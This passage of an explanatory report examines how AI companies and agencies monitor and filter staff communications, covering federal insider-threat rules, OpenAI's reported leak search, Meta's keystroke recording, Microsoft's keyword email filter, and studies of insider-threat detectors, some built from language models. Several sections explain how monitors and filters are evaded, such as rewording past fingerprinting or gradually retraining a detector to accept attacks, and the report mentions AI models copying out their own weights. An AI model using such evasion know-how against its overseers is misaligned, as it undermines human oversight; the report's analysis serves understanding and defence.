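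The National Insider Threat Task Force says that on every computer that holds or can reach national security information, an agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture the full content of emails and chats, take screenshots, keep shadow copies of files, and set triggers. Ordinary logs are not enough because they lack most of this content. Some agencies go further and can watch an employee's screen almost live.

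Such a system gives its operators a great deal of power over their colleagues. The standards restrict monitoring results to insider-threat staff who need them, and require agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials. Several agencies also have supervisors, peers or outsiders review what the analysts look at, a practice the guide calls "watch the watchers".

The guide also advises agencies to hide the details of their triggers from their own computer departments. System administrators install the monitoring software and have wide access to everything else, so they could most easily get around it and most need watching. The problem is worse at AI companies, because a large share of their staff write software for a living, and the engineers who run the computing clusters could probably work out what most triggers look for.

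The order has an unusually strong provision on whistleblowers. Section 7(e) forbids anyone acting under the order from trying to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, so an agency may not even look for them. The rule is good but hard to follow with software that captures every email, because an analyst often has to read a message to learn that it is protected. The order also creates no rights that a person can enforce in court, so an employee whose lawful report an analyst had deliberately tracked down would have to find a remedy in another law.

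According to the task force, a disclosure is lawful if the law allows the recipient to receive it. The same memo could be a protected report if sent to an inspector general and an unlawful leak if sent to a reporter. Monitoring software can usually read the address on a message, so it could help distinguish the two if someone gave it a list of lawful recipients.

### Which parts bind an AI company

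None of this applies to an AI company that sells only to the public and other businesses. A company that takes on classified work has to follow the rules for contractors, which extend much of the federal programme to industry. *§ 117.1 Purpose*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits those rules to classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop.

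The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires contractors to put a senior official in charge of insider threats, run a programme consistent with the executive order, and inspect their own security at least once a year. The government added the insider-threat requirements in response to a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013 and began checking compliance in December 2016, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) *Insider Threat*. The monitoring requirement covers "any classified IT system", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, which lists the minimum standards for cleared nuclear companies.

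Suppose 80 of an AI company's 3,000 employees work on a classified contract. The company must monitor those 80 on the classified network. All 3,000 also use an ordinary network, where the company trains its commercial models, and the rules don't require it to monitor anyone there. Under the definition in DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016), harm to a contractor's own information counts as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the contractor's duty to protect classified information. The theft of commercial model weights would normally fall outside this definition, however damaging it was.

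The separation is less complete for the 80. A contractor's programme must be able to gather relevant information from across the whole facility. If the government investigates one of the 80, the company must hand over personnel files, supervisors' files and cybersecurity records on request, so a federal investigator could see a bad performance review from the commercial side of the business.

Outside classified work, AI companies choose how much to monitor staff, within the limits of privacy and labour law. They can adopt parts of the federal model, as the draft SL5 standard does when it calls for intensive monitoring of the people closest to the weights. They can also adopt the model's keystroke recording without section 7(e).

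### Searching backwards from a leak

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was using a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff feed the text to this version, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The tool has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

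The story comes from one source, described by The Information as a person familiar with the matter. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way. The Decoder speculated that OpenAI could use an internal AI agent for this. The company's engineers had recently presented the agent, which answers questions about company data and can draw on Slack messages and documents.

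Suppose an article gives the launch date of a new model, names a business partner and mentions a failed test. Four hundred employees had access to the launch plan, 60 were in the Slack channel about the partner, and 35 received the email about the test. Only nine of the 3,000 possible leakers are on all three lists, and the security team can identify them within minutes.

The source may not be among the nine. The comparison works only if one person supplied all three facts, and reporters prefer to have several sources. Someone could also have heard about the test at lunch, and would then not be on any list. Executives' assistants can open nearly everything, so they will turn up in almost every search.

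Searching old messages after an article appears has advantages over monitoring everyone continuously. The search starts from something that has happened, whereas continuous monitoring looks for rare misconduct among thousands of people doing normal work and inevitably raises false alarms. Searching afterwards also leaves most messages unexamined until there is an article to investigate. But the company has to keep everyone's messages searchable, so it records as much as it would for continuous monitoring.

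The larger weakness is that a backward search can only start from a published leak. Ding copied files from Google for a year without prompting a news article, and a government that obtained OpenAI's training methods would have no reason to publish them. AI companies usually justify heavy security by pointing to spies and thieves, but the ChatGPT search, as described, would mostly catch people who talk to the press.

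When a company searches staff messages for the source of a leak, some of the people it finds will have been discussing safety. Suppose an article reveals that a company released a model despite a worrying test result. One researcher had spent a week objecting to the release on Slack. Her messages would contain much of what the article reported, so a search for the published information would probably put her near the top of the results, even if she had never spoken to a reporter. A colleague who kept quiet at work and then called a reporter would be harder to find. The company might well suspect the researcher, who had raised her concerns through the internal channels it had asked her to use.

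### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, recorded its employees far more closely in 2026, to train AI models rather than for security. On 21 April, a researcher in its AI division told colleagues about the Model Capability Initiative. New software on US employees' computers would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted this data because its models were bad at things that people do without thinking, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". He did not explain what counted as sensitive, according to the Reuters story *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training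 data* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

When Meta employees asked whether they could opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The tool could observe them in Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, he answered, "the usual kind?" Meta left out its European staff, which Platformer attributed to European privacy law and worker protections.

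The timing made things worse, because Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had also just described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work", and some employees concluded that they were training their replacements.

Some employees quietly resisted by repeatedly ignoring the consent request or finding device settings that disabled the tool, as heise reported in *After protests*. According to Apostol's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns*, reports emerged in May that MCI was collecting more data than Meta had described and storing it unencrypted. That month, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition warning of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure", as quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Employees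 also complained that the software drained laptop batteries and used so much data that several people noticed it on their home internet connections, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended the programme in a leaked recording of a company meeting. He argued that AI models learn from watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

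In June Meta began letting employees stop the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web, in *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, called this a pause button rather than an off switch. Employees can pause the recording before booking a doctor's appointment, but they can't anticipate a colleague's unexpected message about a divorce. Meta also said that it would summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

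The assurance about access proved wrong before the end of the month. On 18 June, an employee reported that others in the company could access the data, and Meta's first attempt to fix the flaw failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*, which cited Reuters. On Monday 22 June, an internal security notice announced that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at Meta. The data included full prompts, private conversations and "people and performance data". Meta paused the programme that day and told the press before it told its staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

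Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at the data. Bosworth conceded that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. He also told an internal meeting that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", according to Business Insider's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*.

By September more than 1,800 people had signed the petition and the programme was still suspended. Meta indicated that the programme would be optional if it resumed. The company has not explained what it did with the recordings it already had, or whether it trained any model on them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

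The petitioners were right about the breach, and it was a danger to Meta as well as to them. Screen and keystroke recordings put in one place the secrets that need-to-know rules keep separate. Any recordings of what researchers typed inside Meta's closed-off Superintelligence Lab would have been more useful to a spy than a pass to enter the building.

### Function creep

Function creep occurs when data collected for one purpose is used for another. There is no public evidence that Meta's managers used MCI recordings to judge anyone, or that its security team used them to look for leakers, but it would have been easy to do so. The recordings covered much of what the federal standards require for detecting insider threats, including keystrokes and screenshots. The main safeguard against such reuse was a spokesperson's statement, and Meta could change its position.

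Function creep has gone further elsewhere. OpenAI's employees write on Slack for work, and if The Information's source is right, the company now uses those messages as evidence of who talked to a reporter. Equal opportunity complaints that federal employees file to stop discrimination become background material for deciding whether those employees are threats.

Repurposing monitoring data seldom requires bad intent. Suppose a company starts recording logins to catch intruders. A year later, a manager wants to know whether someone who keeps missing deadlines is working on Fridays. The answer is already in the database, getting it would take two minutes, and the request seems fair. Once the company grants it, the next manager can cite it as a precedent.

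The surest protection is to have less data. A company that deletes keystrokes after a week can't search them a year later, whoever asks. But early deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators could not have reconstructed Ding's uploads from a week of logs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of file copying, which reveal little about a person's private life, for a long time, and to delete messages and screen images quickly or never collect them. Some federal agencies also store monitoring data on a separate private network and make the analysts sign confidentiality agreements, unlike a company that leaves it in 45,000 tables open to all its staff.

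### Monitoring for a treaty

Some researchers want an international agreement to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and governments that signed one would need to know whether the others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check. One is to require the same monitoring software, overseen by international inspectors, on the work devices of companies and researchers likely to break the rules, a group that would include OpenAI and Anthropic.

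Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the idea third of twelve measures for organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, behind AI code review and resident auditors. Similar software is already common in companies and on classified government systems. The proposal would add outside inspectors, who could use automated analysis to avoid reading most messages themselves. It is a sketch, and Scher acknowledges that some of the 28 measures may prove undesirable.

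Monitoring work laptops would catch only some violations. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight high-end AI chips provide. So a researcher determined to break the treaty could work on a small private cluster that no inspector knew about. Laptop monitoring is better suited to large, mostly law-abiding companies, whose staff do their research on company machines.

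Inspectors would create their own security problem, because they would be insiders too and some might come from rival countries. A company that had spent years keeping its methods from China might have to let a Chinese inspector examine how its researchers worked.

Monitoring also conflicts with another of Scher's measures, whistleblowing, which comes first on the list of ways to find secret projects. If an employer can read the same monitoring data as the inspectors, it may find out about a whistleblower before they do. An agreement that included both measures would have to give staff a way to reach the inspectors that the employer's software did not record.

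Much of this might matter less if AI systems come to do most AI research, which Scher thinks likely by the time any such agreement is in force. Inspectors could then focus on records of what AI agents did. Few people object to reading an agent's messages, but an agent is much easier to copy and hide than a researcher.

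## Filtering and blocking staff messages

A monitored message still reaches its recipients, whereas a content filter can block or delay a message, and the sender may never find out. Suppose an engineer emails four colleagues on Monday evening to argue for postponing Tuesday's launch, and a filter holds the email until Wednesday. Having heard nothing from her, the colleagues assume she agrees with the launch, while she assumes they don't care about her objection. If an analyst had instead read the email in an archive, that would have intruded on her privacy, but the five would still have discussed her objection before the launch.

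Filters often come as part of data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving a company's systems and can alert someone or block the transfer. A company can usually apply the same software to messages between staff.

### How a filter recognises a message

The simplest method is to compare each message with a list of words and phrases and act on any match. This is cheap, and the company can easily explain a match to the person whose message it stopped. It catches people who are careless or don't know about the list, but misses anyone who changes a letter. The results also depend on whether the software matches parts of words, in which case "rate" will stop every message containing "celebrate", or only whole words, in which case it will miss plurals that aren't on the list.

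A pattern describes the shape of a text. To find payment card numbers, for example, software looks for a run of digits of the right length and then does a short calculation that nine out of ten random numbers fail. AI developers can use patterns to catch passwords and access keys, many of which have a fixed length and start with the same few characters. False alarms are fairly rare because ordinary prose hardly ever contains such a string. But a launch plan or training method has no fixed shape, so patterns can't detect it.

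Fingerprinting can detect text copied from documents that the company already knows are confidential. The software splits each document into short overlapping passages, for example of eight words, and computes a number called a hash from each one. The same passage always gives the same hash, and changing a single word almost certainly gives a different one. The software then processes every message in the same way and counts the matches. Pasting 300 consecutive words of a training plan into an email will produce 293 matches, but rewording the passage may produce none. The method also can't recognise a new memo that nobody has registered.

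A classifier is an AI model that, in this use, sorts messages by their meaning. It gives each message a score, such as the probability that it reveals confidential research, and the company chooses the score above which the filter acts. Classifiers can catch paraphrases and translations that the other methods miss. Their mistakes are harder to contest, because an employee who asks why the filter stopped her email may get only a number. A score based only on the text also doesn't show whether she was entitled to send it. The sentence "The new model helped a tester plan an attack on a waterworks" would get the same score whether she sent it to the head of safety or to a reporter.

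None of these methods works on text the software can't read, such as an encrypted attachment, or on a photograph of a screen taken with a private phone.

### What the filter does next

Once a message matches, the company can respond in four ways, which differ mainly in who finds out:

| Response | What the sender learns | What the recipient gets | Cost of a mistaken match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the sender | That the message may contain something sensitive | The message, if the sender goes ahead | A few seconds |
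| Hold for review | Usually, that someone has to approve it | The message, once a reviewer releases it | Some hours, and a stranger has read it |
| Delay | Often nothing | The message, late | It may arrive after the decision it was about |
| Block silently | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody corrects the mistake, because nobody knows about it |

A warning helps prevent careless mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to someone with the same first name as the intended recipient. It won't stop an employee who means to steal the file, but it does leave a record that they saw the warning and sent the file anyway.

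The security argument for blocking messages silently is that a thief who gets a warning can reword the message until it gets through. But honest employees will also start experimenting once they notice that their messages aren't arriving, and in a large company they may work out the filter's rules within a day or two.

### Microsoft's email filter

Microsoft develops AI models and sells cloud computing through Azure. In the spring of 2025, No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, was campaigning for the company to stop selling Azure to the Israeli military. Protesters interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event in April, and two employees each emailed thousands of coworkers. On Monday 19 May, an engineer named Joe Lopez interrupted the chief executive's speech at Build, the company's annual developer conference. *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*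 (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also sent a mass email. Microsoft fired him that evening.

Two days later, employees noticed that some of their emails were not arriving. They sent test messages and shared them with The Intercept. Emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived many hours late or not at all. Staff also listed the protest slogan "IOF off Azure" among the affected terms, according to HR Grapevine's *Microsoft staff raise alarm over Gaza email content delays* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the protest group put some delays at 24 hours or more. The filter checked both the subject line and the body of an email, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft blocks employees from sending emails that mention “Palestine” or “Gaza”*. Drop Site News' *Microsoft Bans the Word “Palestine” in Internal Emails* described the filter as silent.

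Emails that mentioned Israel went through immediately, as did those containing "P4lestine" or "Palestinian". A plain word list would let "Palestinian" through, because it doesn't contain the exact string "Palestine". 7amleh's *Civil Society & Human Rights Groups Condemn Microsoft’s Discriminatory Censorship on Palestine* (2025), a statement by two campaign groups, listed other political terms that passed, including "IDF", "Ukraine", "abortion" and "gun control".

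Microsoft confirmed that it had taken measures against what its spokesman Frank Shaw called "politically focused emails". He said that tens of thousands of employees had received them over a couple of days, that mass emails on topics unrelated to work were inappropriate, and that the company had a forum for employees who had opted in to political issues. The filter was therefore meant to curb political mail rather than to protect secrets. That aim was reasonable enough, since if 30,000 people each spend half a minute on an email they didn't ask for, the company loses 250 hours of work.

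However, the filter did not fit that purpose, because it also caught emails that were not sent to large groups. Staff told HR Grapevine that it had affected messages to small groups and to the human resources department. Members of the protest group said that it caught emails to a single recipient and reports of discrimination to human resources, according to TRT World's *Microsoft accused of censoring emails mentioning Palestine*. These are the employees' accounts, but The Intercept also concluded that the filter was not limited to mass mailings. Shaw did not explain in the statement why a measure against mass emails would filter by keyword. Email systems generally let an administrator limit the number of recipients or restrict who can write to large mailing lists, which would have stopped mass emails on any subject while letting complaints to human resources through.

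The choice of words also made the filter look partisan, because in practice it mostly targeted one side of one dispute. Microsoft could have answered that nobody was sending mass emails about abortion that week, which may well be true, but that answer would concede that the list was aimed at a single dispute.

Employees kept sending mass emails after Microsoft introduced the filter. On 23 May Nisreen Jaradat, a senior technical support engineer, got past it and wrote to thousands of colleagues under the subject line "You can't get rid of us", according to The Hans India's *Microsoft Employee Defies Email Restrictions to Voice Support for Palestinians*. Mass emails were still going out in August, when Day and Ford reported in *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests* that the company had flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza", deleted some internal posts and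 asked the FBI for information about protests. Microsoft reinstated two employees it had suspended for sending mass emails. Windows Central had called the block temporary, but the later coverage does not record whether or when Microsoft lifted it. In June 2026 a technician at an Italian data centre sent a resignation letter to thousands of coworkers across Europe, according to Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email*.

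Some of what Microsoft had treated as unrelated to work concerned its own product, Azure. Lopez wrote in his May email that data stored on Azure probably included the results of illegal mass surveillance. No one has reported that he had inside evidence. But in September 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had found evidence supporting parts of a Guardian investigation, which had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit used Azure to store large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft cut off some of the services that the unit used.

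In November, Microsoft gave employees a new way to report concerns about how it develops and deploys its technology, with the option to stay anonymous, according to GeekWire. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reported that Microsoft listed this channel, called Trusted Technology Review, among its reforms when it closed its investigation in 2026. The channel is an improvement for employees who have information to report, but it does not replace being able to write to a colleague and ask whether she has noticed the same thing.

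### Amazon's word list

Amazon planned a much broader list three years earlier, for an internal app on which employees would praise each other in posts called "Shout-Outs". According to company documents described in The Intercept's *Leaked* (2022), an "auto bad word monitor" would block any post containing a listed term, and managers could suppress other posts they found inappropriate. Besides insults, the list included "union", "pay raise", "living wage", "grievance", "petition" and "restrooms". According to the documents, the aim was to prevent "a negative associate experience".

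Amazon said it had not approved the programme and might never launch it. It also said it had no plans to screen many of the words and might screen only offensive or harassing ones. According to The Intercept (2022), Democratic members of Congress asked in June 2022 whether the app would comply with federal labour law, which limits employers' power to suppress talk about pay and conditions.

The list in the plan, which is mainly of historical interest, also included "threat", "ethics", "concerned", "fire" and "This is concerning". Whoever drew it up was presumably thinking about morale, but people use these words when something is wrong, and an employee could hardly write a polite safety warning without one of them.

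### Brokers and classified networks

US brokerage firms have long screened their staff's messages with word lists, for a purpose that is easier to defend. A broker can cheat customers by email, so the rules require firms to supervise what brokers write. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, let each firm decide in *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) whether to review messages with software, by hand, or both. A firm might list phrases such as "guaranteed profit" and have a supervisor read every email that contains one.

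Supervisors often read an email after the customer has received it, so much of this review is closer to monitoring than to filtering. A firm that does not review all correspondence before it goes out must train its staff, document the training and check that they follow the procedures, according to *FINRA Rule 3110.06*, a summary by Global Relay, which sells message archiving.

The brokers' rules are stricter for material sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a senior supervisor has to approve much of it in advance. A proposal from July 2026 would replace much of this advance approval with a risk-based standard, but keep it for research reports aimed at retail investors. It would leave the flexible rules for ordinary correspondence unchanged, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Unlike these rules, Microsoft's filter apparently did not distinguish between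 mass mailings and individual letters.

Brokers' word lists have well-known gaps. The 2007 guidance warned that search software might miss encrypted or password-protected documents, that firms had to be able to review messages in every language they did business in, and that they might also need to read random samples, according to InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance*. Lists also become outdated. FINRA fined Raymond James, a brokerage group, over its email supervision. One of its units had not regularly tested whether its list worked, and had added and removed words only to reduce false alarms, according to Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*. Behavox sells competing software, but the mistake is easy to make because people reading the alerts see the false alarms and not the emails that the list missed.

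Firms are also supposed to use these reviews to find and deal with customer complaints, according to Global Relay's summary of the wider rule. When the software flags an angry letter, the letter goes to someone who has a duty to act on it.

Governments use stricter filters where a classified network connects to a less secret one. Software there checks each file for classification markings such as "SECRET", searches it for listed code words, removes hidden data and rejects file types that it can't inspect. A person also has to approve some transfers. Companies can similarly label export-controlled files and set their email system to refuse to send them outside the company. Both methods work well against accidental leaks but don't reliably stop someone who removes the label and rewrites the contents.

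A filter at the edge of a network does not restrict what people inside it say to each other. Two cleared analysts can discuss a secret project on the classified network in any words they like. An AI developer would be following this model if it fingerprinted its training code and blocked copies from leaving the company, but not if it applied a word list to internal chat.

### Who a word list catches

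Suppose an AI developer puts the word "exfiltration", which means copying data out of a system without permission, on a list that applies to all messages. The company has 2,000 staff, of whom 100 work on safety, and everyone sends 40 messages a day. The word appears in 5% of the safety staff's messages and in 0.1% of everyone else's. Each day the filter catches:

- from safety staff, 100 × 40 × 0.05 = 200 messages
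- from everyone else, 1,900 × 40 × 0.001 = 76 messages

Safety staff make up 5% of the company but account for 72% of the 276 daily hits. If the hits fall at random within each group, about 87% of safety staff will have at least one message caught on a given day, compared with about 4% of other staff. If the company holds these messages and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews will take 23 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs.

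The company in this example did not intend to target its safety team. Safety researchers often write "exfiltration" because they study, among other things, whether an AI model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Filtering for "jailbreak", "pathogen" or the code name of an unreleased model would have the same effect. Much of what an AI developer keeps secret is secret because it is dangerous. For example, a method for getting past a model's safeguards is confidential because other people could use it, but a researcher who wants to warn a colleague that it works has to describe it.

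A warning has to be explicit to be useful, whereas a thief can attach a file called "holiday photos" and write nothing. A filter based on a word list therefore tends to catch the people who explain themselves. A better classifier would wrongly flag fewer jokes and passing mentions, but even one that interpreted every message correctly would flag a clear warning about a dangerous result, because the warning does contain confidential information.

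The company could reduce the damage by filtering only messages that leave its network. If 2% of each group's messages do, hits would fall from 276 a day to between five and six. Safety staff would still account for 72% of them, but each researcher would have a message caught about once every 25 working days instead of twice a day. Researchers could also discuss exfiltration with colleagues without interference. The filter would still catch a researcher's email to a regulator unless the company had exempted the regulator's address.

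## How well monitoring finds insiders

When monitoring software makes a mistake, an innocent employee becomes a suspect, which is more serious than the delayed or lost message caused by a filter's mistake. Even good software will often make this mistake, because very few employees are malicious and any of the others can set off an alarm.

The detection rate is the share of malicious insiders whom a system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of staff who are malicious, then

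precision = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing from it. In a year, its software flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 4.5 thieves on average and about 50 innocent people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are thieves, is about 8%.

A precision of 8% can still be useful if an alarm leads only to a discreet review, because 55 reviews a year are a small burden for finding four or five thieves. It would be far too low if an alarm led straight to a suspension, since most of the people suspended would be innocent.

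False alarms are a bigger problem when software scores people every day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person per working day, instead of 1%, this company would get five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. If they fall at random, 22% of the innocent staff will set off at least one. If each of the five thieves also sets off one alarm, precision is 0.4%. For half of the alarms to be right, the software could raise only one false alarm per 250,000 person-days worked.

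### Tests on simulated companies

Most published tests use Carnegie Mellon University's CERT data sets. These contain the logs of an imaginary organisation, including logins, emails, web visits and files copied to USB drives, with a few scripted thefts and acts of sabotage. In the version called r4.2, 70 of the 1,000 workers are malicious, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). That is 70 times the share in the example above.

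*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, August 2026) tested a detector made of two language models on version r5.2, which has 99 malicious workers among 2,000. The first model scores each group of ten logged events on 17 risks, such as USB use and after-hours activity. The second reads the scores in order and labels each group malicious or benign. Running the models on all the logs would have taken too much computing, so the test used 9,571 groups from in and around the scripted attacks, 46% of them malicious. The best version of the detector caught 94.5% of the malicious groups, and 48.6% of the groups it flagged were malicious.

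Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 46%. The published numbers imply that the detector also flagged about 86% of the harmless groups. At that rate, if one group in a thousand were malicious, only about one alarm in 900 would be right. The harmless groups may have been unusually hard to tell from the malicious ones, though, because they came from the attackers' own logs just before and after the attacks. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that precision would be lower on realistic data and make no claim about false alarms in normal use.

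A test with many malicious cases would flatter even a much better detector. The table shows what happens to the precision of the invented company's software, which flags 90% of malicious cases and 1% of the others, as those cases become rarer:

| Share of cases that are malicious | Where that share comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | The sample that Alghamdi and colleagues tested | 99% |
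| 7% | Workers in CERT r4.2 | 87% |
| 0.1% | The invented company | 8% |
| 0.01% | One thief among 10,000 staff | 0.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is even less informative. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used 385 log entries, four of which were threats. According to the paper, a model could get nearly perfect accuracy on these entries by never reporting a threat. Both models in the study found all four threats, but one raised false alarms slightly more than 10% of the time.

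Some researchers report false alarms per day, which is closer to what a security team needs to know. On CERT r4.2, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reduced false alarms from about 80 a day with simple rules to about six, which is still a lot for a company of 1,000. It scored 0.675 for identifying the right people on F1, a measure that combines detection rate and precision and has a maximum of 1. Another method in the paper raised less than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders. The paper also wrongly calls CERT a real enterprise data set.

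### Whom the software suspects

For *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026), an independent researcher, built a different simulated company and had ten language models look for three insiders among 48 innocent employees. Eight of the models earned the same F1 score, 0.80, for their final verdicts. But when Flynt gave the models records from before any misconduct had begun, most of those eight flagged about 2% of the innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 81% (39 of 48). Flynt describes a model that flags so many innocent people as a review system rather than a detection system.

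The same eight models also accused a victim. In the simulation, a malicious employee named Jax calls a colleague, Chris, and shortly afterwards someone logs into Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call with the login. Only two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked out that Chris could not be the intruder, since his normal work had continued on his usual devices that day. Stronger models have come out since March and may well do better at this kind of reasoning.

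The test's definition of success is a harder problem to fix, because a model gains points for flagging an insider who never sends anything out of the company. Tasha, one of the three insiders in the simulation, is "disgruntled". She writes passive-aggressive messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets. Jax, who does steal, writes in a deliberately neutral tone, and two models missed the change in his messages but caught the change in hers. A developer that chose its software by this score might buy a product that is good at finding resentful employees, whether or not they had taken anything.

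A worker's score can also depend on who the worker is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on written summaries of CERT workers' ordinary days and scored each new day by how badly the model predicted it. Each summary included the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality traits. When Angdembay attached a different person's profile to the same activity, the model predicted the activity less well, so changing only the profile could make a day look more suspicious.

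The usual way of grading such detectors hides this. It measures how often a day of misuse gets a higher score than a normal day, where guessing would give 0.5. But in more than 99% of the comparisons, the two days belong to different people. When Angdembay compared each insider's bad days only with that insider's own normal days, the result was 0.684 using the full score. It rose to 0.851 when the score counted only behaviour and left out how well the model predicted the profile.

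Angdembay tested a common way of showing an analyst why the software flagged someone, which is to point to patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. Switching off five such patterns made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misuse than on comparable normal days. The model used these patterns, which seemed to describe wrongdoing, for everybody.

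### Why results on CERT may not carry over

The simulated workers in the CERT dataset behave too regularly. Its designers generated normal activity by random sampling from assumed probabilities, but people in a large company behave in far more varied ways, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google staff about the company's own detector. A real researcher might download 400 files the night before a long flight, or log in at three in the morning because a training run has crashed. Software that has only been exposed to simulated activity is likely to raise more false alarms about people like this than its test results suggest.

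The attacks are artificial too, and *Chimera* (2025) describes many of the scripted scenarios in such data sets as ad hoc and tied to particular computer systems. In its own data set, language models play the employees. Flynt reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on the new data. The new data is also simulated, so 0.83 is not an estimate of performance at a real company, but the drop suggests that detectors scored 0.99 partly because CERT is easy.

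CERT also lacks records that a modern AI developer would have, such as Slack conversations and discussions of proposed code changes. Researchers keep using it mainly because real companies don't share their employees' logs.

### What Google found on its own staff

Google has used Facade since 2018. Facade checks whether an employee would be likely to open a particular file, rather than counting how many files they open. One part of the system summarises the employee's role, team, projects and meetings. Another summarises the file by who has opened it before. Facade compares the two summaries and gives a poor match a high score. It learns from ordinary access records and artificial mismatches, so it needs no examples of real theft.

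Fifteen Google employees tested the system by acting as thieves. They chose targets outside their normal work, including AI research, where they looked for unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used only the access they already had and took nothing out of the company. Kantchelian and colleagues then checked where the system ranked roughly 1,000 of the volunteers' actions among all other activity at Google.

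Analysts who examined the ten most suspicious people each day would have found three or four of the 15. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, that means examining fewer than one person in 10,000 a day. This performance is far better than any of the results on CERT. With the same performance, a company of 5,000 would examine one person every other day, about 125 a year, and might find one of its five thieves. These figures assume that analysts recognise every thief they examine.

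Checking single actions was less practical, because analysts would have had to examine one in every 10,000 to catch attacks on three of the four kinds of target. At Google, that would mean examining thousands of actions a day.

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade is unsuitable for detecting a rogue employee's access to sensitive files that are relevant to that employee's job, and that Google relies on other defences for this. Facade was already running when Linwei Ding spent a year copying files about Google's AI supercomputers. If he needed those files for his work, opening them would have looked normal, and only a system that tracked where he sent them could have detected anything unusual.

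Facade also became less effective when the researchers repeatedly added the attackers' actions to its training data as if they were normal. After a few repetitions it still caught some of them, but after 256 it did worse than chance. An employee who opened the wrong files every week for years might therefore train the system to treat this as normal, although the first few times would still stand out.

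The method doesn't work for AI agents because it relies partly on information about a person's colleagues, and agents have no colleagues. At developers where agents do much of the work, such a system therefore doesn't cover a growing share of the activity.

### How real insiders get caught

Most of what researchers know about real cases comes from fraud. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories and lists what first brought them to light:

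| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Review by management | 13% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| Surveillance | 2% |

Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed almost a quarter of all the frauds. Automated monitoring exposed 3%, even though just under half of the victim organisations had some form of proactive data monitoring. Frauds found by automated monitoring were detected a median of seven months after they began, compared with 12 months for those found through tips.

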